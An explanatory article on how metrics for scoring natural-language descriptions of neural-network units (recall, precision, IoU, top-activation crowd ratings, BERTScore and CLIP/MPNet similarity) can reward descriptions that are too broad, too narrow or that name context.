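# Evaluation metrics that reward misleading neuron descriptions

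## What does a score for a neuron description measure?

A neuron description is a word or short phrase, such as "table lamp" or "bicycle wheel", that states which inputs make one small part of a neural network respond. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, use such descriptions to find out what a network has learned and how far to rely on it. Software now writes most descriptions, in bulk. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited one project that had described 300,000 neurons of the language model GPT-2 XL. Nobody checks that many by hand, so each description gets a score. People use the scores to decide which descriptions to believe, and whether that is wise depends on what the score rewards.

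### Units, activations and descriptions

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple calculations. A unit is any part of the network that produces one number per input, called the unit's activation. The simplest case is a single neuron. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, the unit is usually a channel, which is a coarse map of one filter's responses across the image. Researchers take the average or maximum of those responses to get a single number. A unit can also be a direction (a weighted combination of neurons) or a feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that splits a layer's activity into many rarely active parts.

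To see what a unit responds to, researchers run a collection of inputs, called the probing dataset, through the network and record the activations. In early work, people looked at the inputs that activated a unit most strongly and named what they had in common. Network Dissection (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes as perhaps the first automated method, instead compares each unit with a fixed list of concepts in labelled images. Newer methods either give the most strongly activating images to a model that writes a caption, or pick from a long list the phrase that an image-and-text model places closest to those images. Nearly all of them look only at strong activations, and *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) attributes many misleading labels to this.

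Huang and colleagues read a neuron description as the claim that the neuron activates on "all and only" the inputs that the description picks out. In their example, the description "years between 2000 and 2003" is wrong about "2001" if the neuron doesn't activate on it, and incomplete if the neuron also activates on "pizza". A good description therefore has to fit the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly and also be right about the inputs that leave it inactive, which are usually the vast majority.

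The claim concerns only inputs. Huang and colleagues separately test a neuron's effect on the network's output by replacing its activation with another value and checking whether the model's answer changes. A description that passes the test on inputs can still fail this one.

### Two lists and four counts

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, showed that almost all evaluations of neuron descriptions compare the same two lists, whether they show pictures to paid raters, measure overlap with outlined objects, or ask a language model to guess activations. The first list, the activation vector, holds the unit's activation on each input in the probing dataset. The second, the concept vector, records whether the description applies to each input, or the probability that it does. With human raters, an entry can be the share who said yes. A metric computes a number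 from the two lists.

Some metrics, such as correlation, use the concept and activation vectors as they are. Others need yes-or-no entries. Rounding at one half usually works for the concept vector. The activation vector needs a chosen threshold, commonly set by counting a fixed share of the highest activations as "active" and the rest as "inactive". The unit doesn't determine this threshold, and Oikarinen and colleagues typically pick the share separately for each metric by trying values on a small set of units.

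With both lists in yes-or-no form, every input falls into one of four cells, known together as the confusion matrix:

| | Description applies | Description does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| **Unit active** | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| **Unit inactive** | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

Three metrics follow directly from the counts:

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN). Of the inputs on which the unit is active, this is the share that fit the description.
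- Precision = TP / (TP + FP). Of the inputs that fit the description, this is the share on which the unit is active.
- Intersection over union (IoU) = TP / (TP + FP + FN). This divides the inputs that are both active and described by those that are either.

Precision measures the "all" part of the "all and only" claim, and recall measures the "only" part. IoU falls when either part fails. None of the three formulas includes true negatives.

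Papers disagree about which of the first two is called recall, which makes their results harder to compare. In the table, the description is the prediction and the unit's behaviour is the truth, as in Huang and colleagues and Oikarinen and colleagues. It is equally valid to treat the unit as a detector and the concept as the truth, which swaps false positives with false negatives, and therefore recall with precision. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) used this second convention in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. They showed online workers the 60 image regions that most strongly activated a unit, and asked them to name the common theme and mark the images that did not belong. They called the share that did belong "precision". The unit is active on all 60 images, so under the table's convention the same figure is recall. IoU is the same under both conventions because it treats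 the two kinds of error alike.

### A unit for pets

Oikarinen and colleagues show with six pictures why the choice among these metrics matters. The probing dataset contains a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the unit is active on the first three only. It responds to pets. Four candidate descriptions then score as follows:

| Description | TP | FP | FN | Recall | Precision | IoU |
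|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pet | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| dog | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| animal | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" gets perfect recall because all three active pictures show animals. "Dog" gets perfect precision because the unit is active on every dog. Each ties with the correct description, "pet", on that metric. Searching for the highest recall therefore can't separate "pet" from "animal", or even from "thing", and searching for the highest precision can't separate it from a phrase that fits only one of the two dogs. Only IoU gives "pet" alone the highest score.

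IoU's ranking of the wrong answers is less reliable. It places "dog" above "animal" here because the dataset happens to contain three animals that are not pets. Without the monkey and the flamingo, "animal" would rise to 3/4 and overtake "dog", even though the unit and the descriptions had not changed. If "pet" were not among the candidates, the winner would therefore depend on which animals were in the dataset.

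### Three kinds of wrong description

A description is too broad when it covers more than the unit responds to, as "animal" does for the pets unit, and too narrow when it covers less. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of "black cat" for a unit that is active on all cats. A description can also easily be too narrow when a unit responds to several unrelated things. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, report a unit that detects "dog faces and cupcakes". A label that mentions only the dogs would correctly describe some of the inputs but miss the cupcakes.

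A context label names something that usually accompanies the true trigger. Bouanani and colleagues found an SAE feature that responds to spiderwebs but that several labelling methods had labelled "spider", because nearly all the images that activate it most strongly show a spider in its web. They also give the example of a unit that detects cartons being labelled "cat", because cats like boxes. In a model for skin lesions, several methods labelled one feature "trichoscopic close-up", which describes how the pictures were taken. Similar pictures taken with the same technique barely activated the feature, and the better label was "longitudinal nail streaks".

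Bouanani and colleagues' method labelled one unit of the image classifier ResNet-50 "thatch palm", a type of palm tree. Two rival methods made different kinds of error on the same unit. One gave "palm", which is too broad, and the other gave "resort area", which is where such palms tend to stand.

A context label can both cover inputs it shouldn't and miss inputs it should cover. Oikarinen and colleagues classify context labels as "too broad", on the grounds that all the strong inputs contain the named thing but many other inputs do too. This accounts for only the first kind of error. For the spiderweb feature, the label "spider" covers spiders that are nowhere near a web, but it also misses an empty web that is among the feature's five strongest images. How many errors of each kind a label makes depends on how consistently the trigger and the thing the label names appear together in the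 probing dataset. If neither ever appears there without the other, no metric computed on whole images can distinguish them.

### A unit that is active on one image in a hundred

The pets unit is active on half of its dataset. Real units are often far more selective, and SAE features are selective by design. A more typical example is a unit that is active on exactly 100 images in a probing dataset of 10,000, so its activation frequency, written γ, is 0.01. This unit has three candidate labels. The correct label applies to exactly those 100 images. The too-broad label applies to those 100 and 100 others. The too-narrow label applies to only 50 of the 100.

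| Label | TP | FP | FN | TN | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 0 | 0 | 9,900 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Too broad | 100 | 100 | 0 | 9,800 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Too narrow | 50 | 0 | 50 | 9,900 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Recall still doesn't penalize the too-broad label, precision still doesn't penalize the too-narrow one, and IoU halves for either error. The column of true negatives has changed. The too-broad label is wrong about half of the images it covers, yet it agrees with the unit on 9,900 of 10,000 images, so its simple accuracy, the share of inputs on which label and unit agree, would be 99 percent. The too-narrow label misses half of the unit's images but agrees with the unit on 9,950, for an accuracy of 99.5 percent. A context label that applied to 200 images, including 90 of the unit's 100, would have a recall of 0.9, a precision of 0.45 and an IoU of 90/210,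 or about 0.43.

The example is idealised, like those Oikarinen and colleagues use to analyse metrics theoretically. Their ideal unit outputs 1 when a concept is present and 0 when it is absent, and they vary its activation frequency from about one input in two to one in 10,000. Real units have graded activations and rarely match any phrase this closely. But in the ideal case the correct label is known, so if a metric cannot separate the three labels there, the problem is with the metric rather than the unit.

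### Four choices behind every score

Any evaluation requires choosing a metric, a source for the concept vector, the granularity of the two lists, and a probing dataset. Changing any of these can alter the score of the same description for the same unit, but researchers often make all four choices without much comment. Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 metrics, many of which fail simple tests of whether they detect a wrong label.

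Scoring a description requires deciding which inputs fit it. Existing labels are the cleanest source, but they cover only the concepts that the annotators thought of. Human raters can judge any phrase, but they are expensive, so researchers tend to show them only a few images. A model can estimate how well a phrase fits each image, as in one of Bouanani and colleagues' tests, but the score is then partly a test of that model. An image generator can also produce new pictures from the description, with the prompt serving as the label. Ordinary images then usually count as examples without the concept, although some may well contain it.

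Granularity is the size of the piece that gets its own entry in the lists. A piece can be a whole image, a patch, a pixel or, in text, a token (a word or part of one). Bau and colleagues enlarge a unit's coarse map to the size of the image, keep the most active regions, and compare them pixel by pixel with outlines of labelled objects. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, use patches, which let them imitate the token-by-token scores of language models. Finer pieces can expose context labels. A spider and its web share an image but occupy mostly different pixels, so a score on pixels can catch a confusion that a score on whole images would miss. Srinivas, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025), in *SAND*, apply this to writing descriptions by masking out the parts of the image where the unit is inactive before asking what the picture shows.

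The probing dataset limits what a score can reveal. Bau and colleagues concede that a unit will score poorly if it matches a concept missing from their labelled images, even if the concept is clear to a person. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* that different probing datasets lead to very different explanations of the same model. Oikarinen and colleagues add that a description should be scored on different inputs from those used to write it, since it can fit incidental features of the original inputs.

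*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats the probing dataset as a random sample. It shows mathematically that if the inputs are drawn independently and the list of candidate concepts is finite, the concept that scores best on the sample is close to the best available in general. The gap depends on the length of the list and on how quickly the metric converges as the sample grows. This result limits the error from an unlucky sample, but not the error from a bad metric. If a metric gives "animal" and "pet" the same score, more pictures of animals will not separate them.

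*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) includes an example of how much a score can change with the choice of metric, label source, granularity and dataset. Unit 150 of a network trained to recognise scenes responds to airplanes. Compared pixel by pixel with outlines of airplanes in pictures of scenes, it has an IoU of 9.0 percent. As a detector of airplane images in ImageNet, a different dataset with one class label per image, it has a balanced accuracy of 85.6 percent, which is the average of its accuracy on airplanes and its accuracy on everything else. All four choices differ between the two scores, which are not on a common scale. Random guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50 percent, while the original Network Dissection work counted a unit as a detector once its IoU passed 4 percent.

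## Why do labels that are too general score well on the strongest activations?

The most common way to test a description with people is to show them the images that activate a unit most strongly and ask whether the description fits. The score is the share of images it fits. Oikarinen and colleagues showed that this score measures recall, so it doesn't penalize a label for being far too general.

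### What the raters measure

Raters in such a study see only images on which the unit is active. Every image is therefore either a true positive or a false negative, and the share that fit the label is its recall. Raters never see false positives, so the score doesn't count them.

Replacing a label with a broader one that covers everything the first did can't lower the score, because every image that fitted the first label still fits, and others may now fit too. If the correct label gets a perfect score, so does any broader label that covers it, even one as general as "object".

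In the running example, the unit is active on 100 of 10,000 images. Raters rarely see all 100, and when they see fewer, the score also depends on which images activate the unit most strongly. The table gives the range of possible scores when raters see the top 60 or the top 15, the numbers that two of the best-known studies used.

| Label | Fits, of the unit's 100 images | Score on all 100 | Score on the top 60 | Score on the top 15 |
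|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Too broad | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Context | 90 | 0.9 | 0.83 to 1 | 0.33 to 1 |
| Too narrow | 50 | 0.5 | 0.17 to 0.83 | 0 to 1 |

The too-broad label ties with the correct one in every column. The too-narrow label scores lower only if some of the images it misses are among those that activate the unit most strongly. If a unit is active on all cats but most active on black ones, "black cat" could score 15 out of 15.

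Raters looking at fifteen pictures of table lamps would probably balk at the label "object", especially if asked how well it describes the pictures rather than whether it is true of them. That may keep absurdly general labels from winning, but it doesn't help raters choose between plausible labels such as "table lamp" and "lamp", because the pictures don't show whether the unit also responds to floor lamps.

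### Seas without boats

Labels that describe the context score well for the same reason. Suppose a unit responds to boats, and all 100 boat pictures in the dataset show the sea. "Sea" then fits every one of the unit's strongest images, just as "boat" does. If the dataset also contains 300 pictures of empty sea that don't activate the unit, "sea" has a precision of only 0.25, but raters wouldn't notice unless they saw some of those pictures. A picture of a boat on a trailer would also count against "sea" if it activated the unit strongly enough to be in the top set.

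Highlighting the part of each image that activates the unit helps somewhat. If the highlight covers the hull, "sea" looks less plausible. But this requires a unit with a map of responses across the image, and the highlight may be too coarse to separate a boat from the water around it.

### How the main studies did it

Zhou and colleagues recruited workers from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to name the theme of a unit's top 60 images, mark the images that didn't fit, and assign the theme to one of six groups, ranging from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. When counting the kinds of themes in each layer, the researchers included only units for which more than 75 percent of the images fitted the theme, which was around 60 percent of the units in each layer.

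Before they could submit their answers, the workers also had to reject three check images, chosen because the unit's scores on them were strongly negative. These were the only images in the design that showed what the unit did not respond to, but they were meant to catch careless workers and were too few to test a label. They would have counted against the label "sea" only if one of them had shown an empty sea. Because workers wrote the themes themselves, the score mostly measured how much the 60 images had in common.

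Bau and colleagues used the same kind of test to check labels chosen by a program. Raters saw 15 images per unit, with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, and answered yes or no to whether a phrase described most of the patches. This in effect tested whether recall on those patches was above one half. The network was a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained to recognise places. The comparison covered only the 882 of its 1,376 convolutional units for which raters had agreed with an earlier human-written label. The program's labels passed 37 percent of the time in the lowest layer and 71 percent in the highest. Human-written labels, which a second group of raters judged, passed 82 percent of the time in the lowest layer and 91 percent in the highest.

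These pass rates are closer to an upper bound on the share of correct labels than to an estimate of it, because labels that are too general also pass. For one unit, the program chose "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines". If the patches that activate the unit most strongly all show crosswalks, both labels pass, although only "horizontal lines" implies that the unit also responds to fences and window blinds.

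In 2023 Oikarinen and Weng ran a crowd study for CLIP-Dissect, their method for labelling units with the image-and-text model CLIP. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes the study as following the same pattern, in which raters saw a unit's most activating inputs next to one or more descriptions and rated how well they matched. Oikarinen and Weng also co-wrote this critique, so they were criticising their own earlier design.

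The images below the top 60 can look very different. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) ran 721,536 images through AlexNet and used their class labels in place of raters. For one unit, 59 of the top 60 images showed monarch butterflies, a score of 0.98. The dataset contained 1,241 monarchs, so 1,182 fell outside the top 60.

That last comparison is a little unfair, since no unit could fit more than 60 monarchs into 60 places, but the other evidence is stronger. The unit's activation was zero on 72 monarchs. At the threshold that best separated monarchs from everything else, over 99 percent of the images above it showed something else, partly because only about one image in 580 showed a monarch. The label "monarch butterfly" therefore fits the unit's strongest activations but describes most of its activity badly. Gale and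 colleagues conclude that the unit responds to unknown features that are more common in monarchs than in other classes.

### Is it too expensive to look elsewhere?

Rating only the top images saves money because recall doesn't depend on the inactive ones, so they don't need labels. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues paid 0.4 cents for each judgement of one image. At that rate, having three raters check one description of one unit would cost 18 cents for the top 15 images and about $600 for all 50,000 images in a typical probing dataset.

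Random sampling doesn't solve this, because most concepts are rare. If a label fits one image in 100, a random sample of 180 images contains about two that fit, and roughly one such sample in six contains none.

Rater errors also distort scores more when the evaluation includes images outside the top activations. *Beyond Top Activations*, the 2026 version of the same work, estimates that Mechanical Turk raters got about 23 percent of judgements wrong. In the running example, a single rater with that error rate would correctly accept about 77 of the 100 images that fit the correct label and wrongly accept about 2,277 of the 9,900 that don't. The correct label would appear to have a precision of about 0.03. On the top images alone, the same rater would lower its score from 1 to about 0.77.

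Weighted sampling, or importance sampling, deals with the rarity of informative images. Researchers draw these images more often, then give each one less weight in the result. Without it, estimates can vary widely. The too-broad label fits the unit's 100 images and 100 others, and a random draw of 100 inactive images would include about one of those others. The estimated precision would be 1 if the draw included none of them, 0.5 if it included one, and 0.34 if it included two.

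Now suppose a model that takes little compute picks out 400 inactive images that might fit, including all 100 that do. Raters could judge 80 of these, each standing for 5 images, and 20 of the remaining 9,500, each standing for 475. About 20 of the first group would fit, which gives the correct estimate of 100 false positives. This takes the same number of ratings as before, but the estimate depends much less on luck. However, if the model missed some fitting images and one of them turned up among the 20, that rating would add 475 to the estimate.

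*Beyond Top Activations* uses this idea to estimate the correlation between activations and labels over the whole dataset. The estimate is least noisy when the chance of drawing an image is proportional to |ā × c̄|, where ā is the distance of the image's activation from the unit's average, in standard deviations, and c̄ is the same quantity for the concept vector. Because c̄ is unknown until the raters answer, the paper uses a guess from SigLIP, an image-and-text model. One image in five is instead drawn uniformly at random, so that every image has some chance of appearing. In the earlier version, Oikarinen and colleagues found that sampling by the square of the activation alone also beat uniform sampling, so this is an option when no such model is available.

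To account for rater errors, the team computes the probability that a label fits from the raters' answers, the error rate and a starting guess. If the starting guess is 5 percent, three yes answers out of three raise the probability to only about 66 percent, and two out of three raise it to 15 percent. A simple majority vote would count both results as a definite yes.

Together the two techniques cut the study's cost about 40-fold, from an estimated $90,000 to $2,160. The team evaluated 1,000 pairs of units and descriptions, using five labelling methods on 100 units in each of two image classifiers. Three raters judged 180 images per pair.

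The best method, Linear Explanations, reached an average correlation of only about 0.2. It was the only one of the five that tries to fit a unit's whole range of activations. Two newer methods that use large language models did no better than simpler ones. The team attributes this partly to uneven quality and partly to the newer methods' focus on the strongest inputs, which leads to descriptions that are too specific.

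The ranking calls for some caution because the setup could favour Linear Explanations. That method used SigLIP to write its descriptions, and SigLIP also provided the starting guesses for interpreting the ratings. In the earlier version of the study, Linear Explanations still came first when every image got the same starting guess, but by a smaller margin. Oikarinen and colleagues also suggest that methods based on top inputs might do better on SAE features, which more often respond to a single thing. The old test is still inadequate, because it could not have revealed that descriptions fitted the top images and little else.

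### The BERT illusion

The best-known warning about top inputs is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021). BERT is a language model whose final layer represents a sentence as 768 numbers. The paper treats each number as a neuron and examines the sentences that activate it most strongly.

Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the ones that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. Among 58,645 sentences from a Wikipedia-based question-answering dataset, the top ones were about historical events and began with a date. Among 198,085 sentences from novels, the top ones described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Someone using any one of these datasets would have found a clear label for the neuron, but the three labels are unrelated.

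To find out how common this was, the team added a fourth dataset of 203,736 Wikipedia sentences and had pairs of annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. The annotators knew which dataset each set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) |
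| Top sentences for a random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) |
| Random sentences | 4 of 29 (14%) |

When annotators found a pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences, it covered 6.8 of them on average. A neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four datasets. Annotators found patterns just as often for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, so a convincing pattern in the top ten sentences is weak evidence that a neuron or direction represents anything in particular.

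By contrast, Bau and colleagues had found that replacing the units of one AlexNet layer with random mixtures cut the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit by 80 percent. Both the networks and the tests differed. Bau and colleagues measured overlap with labelled regions across a whole dataset, whereas the other test looked for a common theme among ten examples.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of the illusion to the datasets. Each one covers a narrow slice of language, and a simple classifier could use BERT's embeddings to identify which dataset a sentence came from. Within each slice, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the extreme end of almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Annotators also differed a lot in how many patterns they found, from about 0.6 to 1.6 per direction. If the datasets cause much of the illusion, the remedy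 is to use several of them, as the paper recommends.

But the paper also gives reasons to think the top sentences themselves are misleading. A sentence usually involves several concepts, so ten sentences can share something other than what the neuron encodes. The researchers therefore divided each neuron's whole range of activations into fifths and counted how often common words appeared in each. For 1.9 percent of neuron-word pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the fifths in all four datasets. That share is small but far larger than chance would produce. Some neurons are therefore consistently related to particular words across datasets, but the top ten sentences are a poor guide to those relationships.

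Both readings seem right, but they need different remedies. Testing on a second dataset would quickly reveal the problem with "questions about songs", because that label doesn't fit the top Wikipedia sentences. It wouldn't reveal that a label is too general. "Sentences containing a name or an object" might well fit the top ten sentences in every dataset, so testing on more datasets would only make the label look more reliable.

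Pooling the datasets doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the strongest examples in the pool may all come from one dataset. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may escape the illusion because it studies neurons that promote one particular next word, which should behave more consistently than neurons in general, and because it uses the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. Its top examples came from at least two parts of the Pile. However, it concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text, and it leaves activations below the maximum range to future work.

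### Has the practice changed?

According to the 2026 abstract of *Beyond Top Activations*, existing crowd studies still typically assess only the highest-activating inputs. Top examples also remain the standard way to present a neuron to readers. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) illustrate neurons this way in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, but it is fairly harmless there because they match neurons across models by correlating activations over all the text or image patches in their data.

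A language model can also replace the raters, but if it sees only activating examples, its scores also measure recall. This matters most for long descriptions. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) split a language-model neuron's weights into dozens of components, describe each one and combine the results into a single description. In head-to-head comparisons, these combined descriptions won two to three times as often as rival descriptions, including ones written from top-activating inputs.

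A broad description may be accurate for a neuron with several unrelated triggers. But in any comparison that uses only activating examples, adding a theme can only help a description, whether or not the neuron responds to that theme. To tell a complete description from a padded one, the judge also needs examples that fit the extra themes, along with the neuron's activations on them. Avrahamy and colleagues run this kind of check on the individual components. They have a model write some texts that match a component's description and others that don't, then compare the neuron's activations on the two.

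The old argument from cost is also much weaker when a model is the judge. *Beyond Top Activations* reports that SigLIP alone, with no human raters, estimated correlations with only about 15 percent more error than the human study.

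## What does similarity to a reference caption reward?

Rating images takes new work for every description. Another approach is to choose a correct text for each unit, called the reference, and measure how close a proposed description comes to it. Once the references exist, software can score any number of descriptions in seconds. Captioning researchers already had many tools for this. *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation* (2024) counts 71 automatic methods, some of which compare a caption with a reference and some with the image. Comparing a description with a reference doesn't involve the unit's activations, so a description gets the same score for any two units that share a reference, however differently those units behave.

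### Matching word by word

The team behind MILAN, the labelling method in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, scored its descriptions with BERTScore. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, designed this metric to recognise paraphrases, which metrics that count shared words often miss. A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when both point the same way. The metric pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text and averages the similarities:

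- Word recall is the average over the reference's tokens.
- Word precision is the average over the description's tokens.
- F1 = 2 × word precision × word recall / (word precision + word recall).

These are averages over words, unlike the recall and precision of the earlier sections, which count images.

Suppose the reference is "table lamp", and the cosine is 0.9 between the two occurrences of "lamp", 0.7 between "table" and "floor", and 0.5 between "lamp" and either of those words. The description "lamp" then has a word precision of 0.9, a word recall of 0.7 and an F1 of 0.79. "Floor lamp" gets 0.8 on all three. The cosines are invented, but they show how a false description can score higher than one that is true but incomplete, because a wrong word that resembles the right one may lower the score less than a missing word does.

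Zhang and colleagues tested a related weakness with sentence pairs that share nearly all their words, such as one about flights from New York to Florida and one about flights from Florida to New York. BERTScore ranked a true paraphrase above a false one about 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 53 to 65 percent for older metrics.

"BERTScore: Evaluating Text Generation with BERT" also compares the metric with human judgements of twelve image-captioning systems. Word recall correlated at 0.89 with the share of a system's captions that people judged at least as good as human-written ones. Word precision correlated at −0.11, and F1, the version MILAN's team used, at only 0.32. The sample is small, but the result counts against F1, because a short, vague caption loses mainly on word recall and can do well on word precision.

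Raw scores fall in a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaled version, (score − b) / (1 − b), where b is the average score of a million random sentence pairs. A rescaled score of zero means the two texts are no more similar than an average random pair.

### Agreeing with annotators more than they agree with each other

To collect references, MILAN's team showed workers on Mechanical Turk the 15 images that most activated a unit, with the active regions highlighted, and asked for one sentence summarising everything inside them. Three people described each of about 20,000 units in seven networks. The team then trained MILAN on six of the networks and scored it on the seventh. The table gives average BERTScores for four such networks, next to the annotators' agreement with each other:

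| Network and training images | Annotators with each other | MILAN | Plain captioner | Network Dissection | Compositional Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| AlexNet, Places | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| ResNet, Places | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.03 |

In every row, MILAN agrees with the annotators more than they agree with each other. That probably doesn't mean it describes units better than people do. Zhang and colleagues keep the highest score when there are several references, so if MILAN was scored that way, each description had three chances to match. A model trained on these annotations also learns their most typical wording. MILAN's descriptions averaged 2.7 words and used about 1,000 different words in total, while the annotators' averaged 4.5 words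 and used 4,600.

The last column shows how much a description's form matters. Compositional Explanations labels units with logical formulas that join concepts with "and", "or" and "not". The MILAN paper attributes the low scores of these formulas partly to their smaller vocabulary and partly to their complexity. But a formula could predict a unit's activations well and still look nothing like an annotator's sentence.

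Differences between similar methods are much smaller. *DeViL* (2023), which trained another captioning method on the same annotations, reports average BERTScores of 0.362 for MILAN, 0.381 for a general captioner called ClipCap and 0.382 for its own method. It argues that small differences in BERTScore can still give a reliable ranking, and its method beat ClipCap more clearly on other language metrics. But those metrics also compare texts, so they can't show which method describes the units better.

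The MILAN paper describes the comparison as a sanity check of its trained models, not as direct evidence that MILAN is a reliable tool for interpretability.

### Is there a correct text?

Three annotators described one unit as "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". If the second is right, the third is far too narrow, but BERTScore treats all three as correct. In a random selection of MILAN's outputs, an annotator wrote "noses" where MILAN wrote "dog noses". We can't tell from the similarity of the two texts whether MILAN was too narrow or the annotator too broad, but testing the unit on images of human noses would help.

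The references also inherit the problems of top-activating images. The MILAN paper describes a unit that responds to grass near animals but not to grass without them. An annotator who saw only the highlighted patches could reasonably write "grass". The description "grass" would then match the reference perfectly, while the more accurate "grass near animals" would score lower because of its extra words.

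Oikarinen and colleagues object to comparing descriptions with a reference caption because this assumes that each unit has a single correct description that researchers can find. They doubt this is true of many real units, since some respond to several unrelated things and others to visual patterns that are hard to put into words. They would rather measure how well a description fits the unit's activations.

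Image captioning has a milder version of the problem. *CapProbe* (2026) points out that valid captions of the same image may share few phrases, and that scoring becomes circular when language models write the references. Scoring a description directly against images removes the need for a reference, but *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026) found that such scores shift with an object's size or position even when annotators consider the caption equally correct.

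Oikarinen and colleagues' objection has a good answer for the final-layer units of an image classifier. Each unit is trained to respond to one class, so the class name, such as "sea lion", is a natural reference, and nobody has to write one from top images. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) bases its main quantitative test on these units. If the classifier makes mistakes, its units won't match their class names perfectly, but the names are much better references than an annotator's guess. It is harder to know whether a method that succeeds on these units also succeeds on hidden units, which have no such reference.

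### Partial credit for the wrong class

If a labelling method can choose from a list that includes the class names, Oikarinen and Weng count how often it picks the right one. Methods that write free text or use another vocabulary would rarely match a name exactly, so for these they compute the cosine similarity between one embedding of the whole label and another of the class name. They do this with two encoders: the text half of CLIP, which learned from matching images with captions, and MPNet, a sentence encoder.

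One of their tests has both exact matches and similarities, which makes it possible to work out how much credit wrong labels get. It covers 267 scene classes whose names were available to both methods. An exact match has a cosine of 1, so the average for the wrong labels follows by subtraction:

| Method | Exactly right | CLIP, all labels | CLIP, wrong labels | MPNet, all labels | MPNet, wrong labels |
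|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 43.8% | 0.889 | 0.80 | 0.670 | 0.41 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 58.1% | 0.911 | 0.79 | 0.702 | 0.29 |

Wrong labels still average about 0.8 in CLIP similarity. A lead of 14 percentage points in correct labels becomes a lead of only 0.022 in CLIP similarity. On ImageNet, Network Dissection averaged 0.69 by CLIP even though its vocabulary lacked the class names. MPNet scores are more spread out, and Network Dissection averaged only 0.30 by that measure.

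Some partial credit is fair, since "seal" is a better answer than "bus" for a sea lion unit. But the average similarity doesn't distinguish a few near misses from many poor answers. It can also be higher for a less accurate method. Oikarinen and Weng compared two versions of their matching rule on ImageNet. The first had a slightly higher MPNet similarity, 0.530 against 0.526, but chose the exact class 87 percent of the time, against 95 percent for the second. The similarity and accuracy measurements used different lists of candidate labels, which may explain part of the reversal.

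Context labels are likely to get partial credit too. "Spider" and "spiderweb" appear in similar captions, so an encoder trained on captions should place the wrong label for the spiderweb feature close to the right one. This is an inference from how encoders learn, not a measured result for neuron descriptions. CLIP similarity may also favour CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to choose its labels, so the MPNet score is a useful check.

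These similarities were still a standard benchmark in March 2026. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, used both to compare their labelling method, SIEVE, with CLIP-Dissect and others. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the two methods came out almost level:

| Method and list of candidate labels | CLIP | MPNet |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect, Network Dissection's concepts | 0.794 | 0.454 |
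| CLIP-Dissect, 3,000 common words | 0.787 | 0.446 |
| SIEVE, Network Dissection's concepts | 0.785 | 0.445 |
| SIEVE, 3,000 common words | 0.791 | 0.455 |

Changing one threshold in SIEVE moved its CLIP similarity between 0.781 and 0.799, a wider range than the whole table covers. The original CLIP-Dissect paper reported a CLIP similarity of 0.746 for the same type of network, ImageNet validation images and 3,000 common words. Gaps of a few thousandths are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another. Rankings also depend on the encoder used to measure similarity. On a network trained to recognise places, a rival method called WWW ranked first of eight entries by MPNet similarity but fifth by CLIP similarity.

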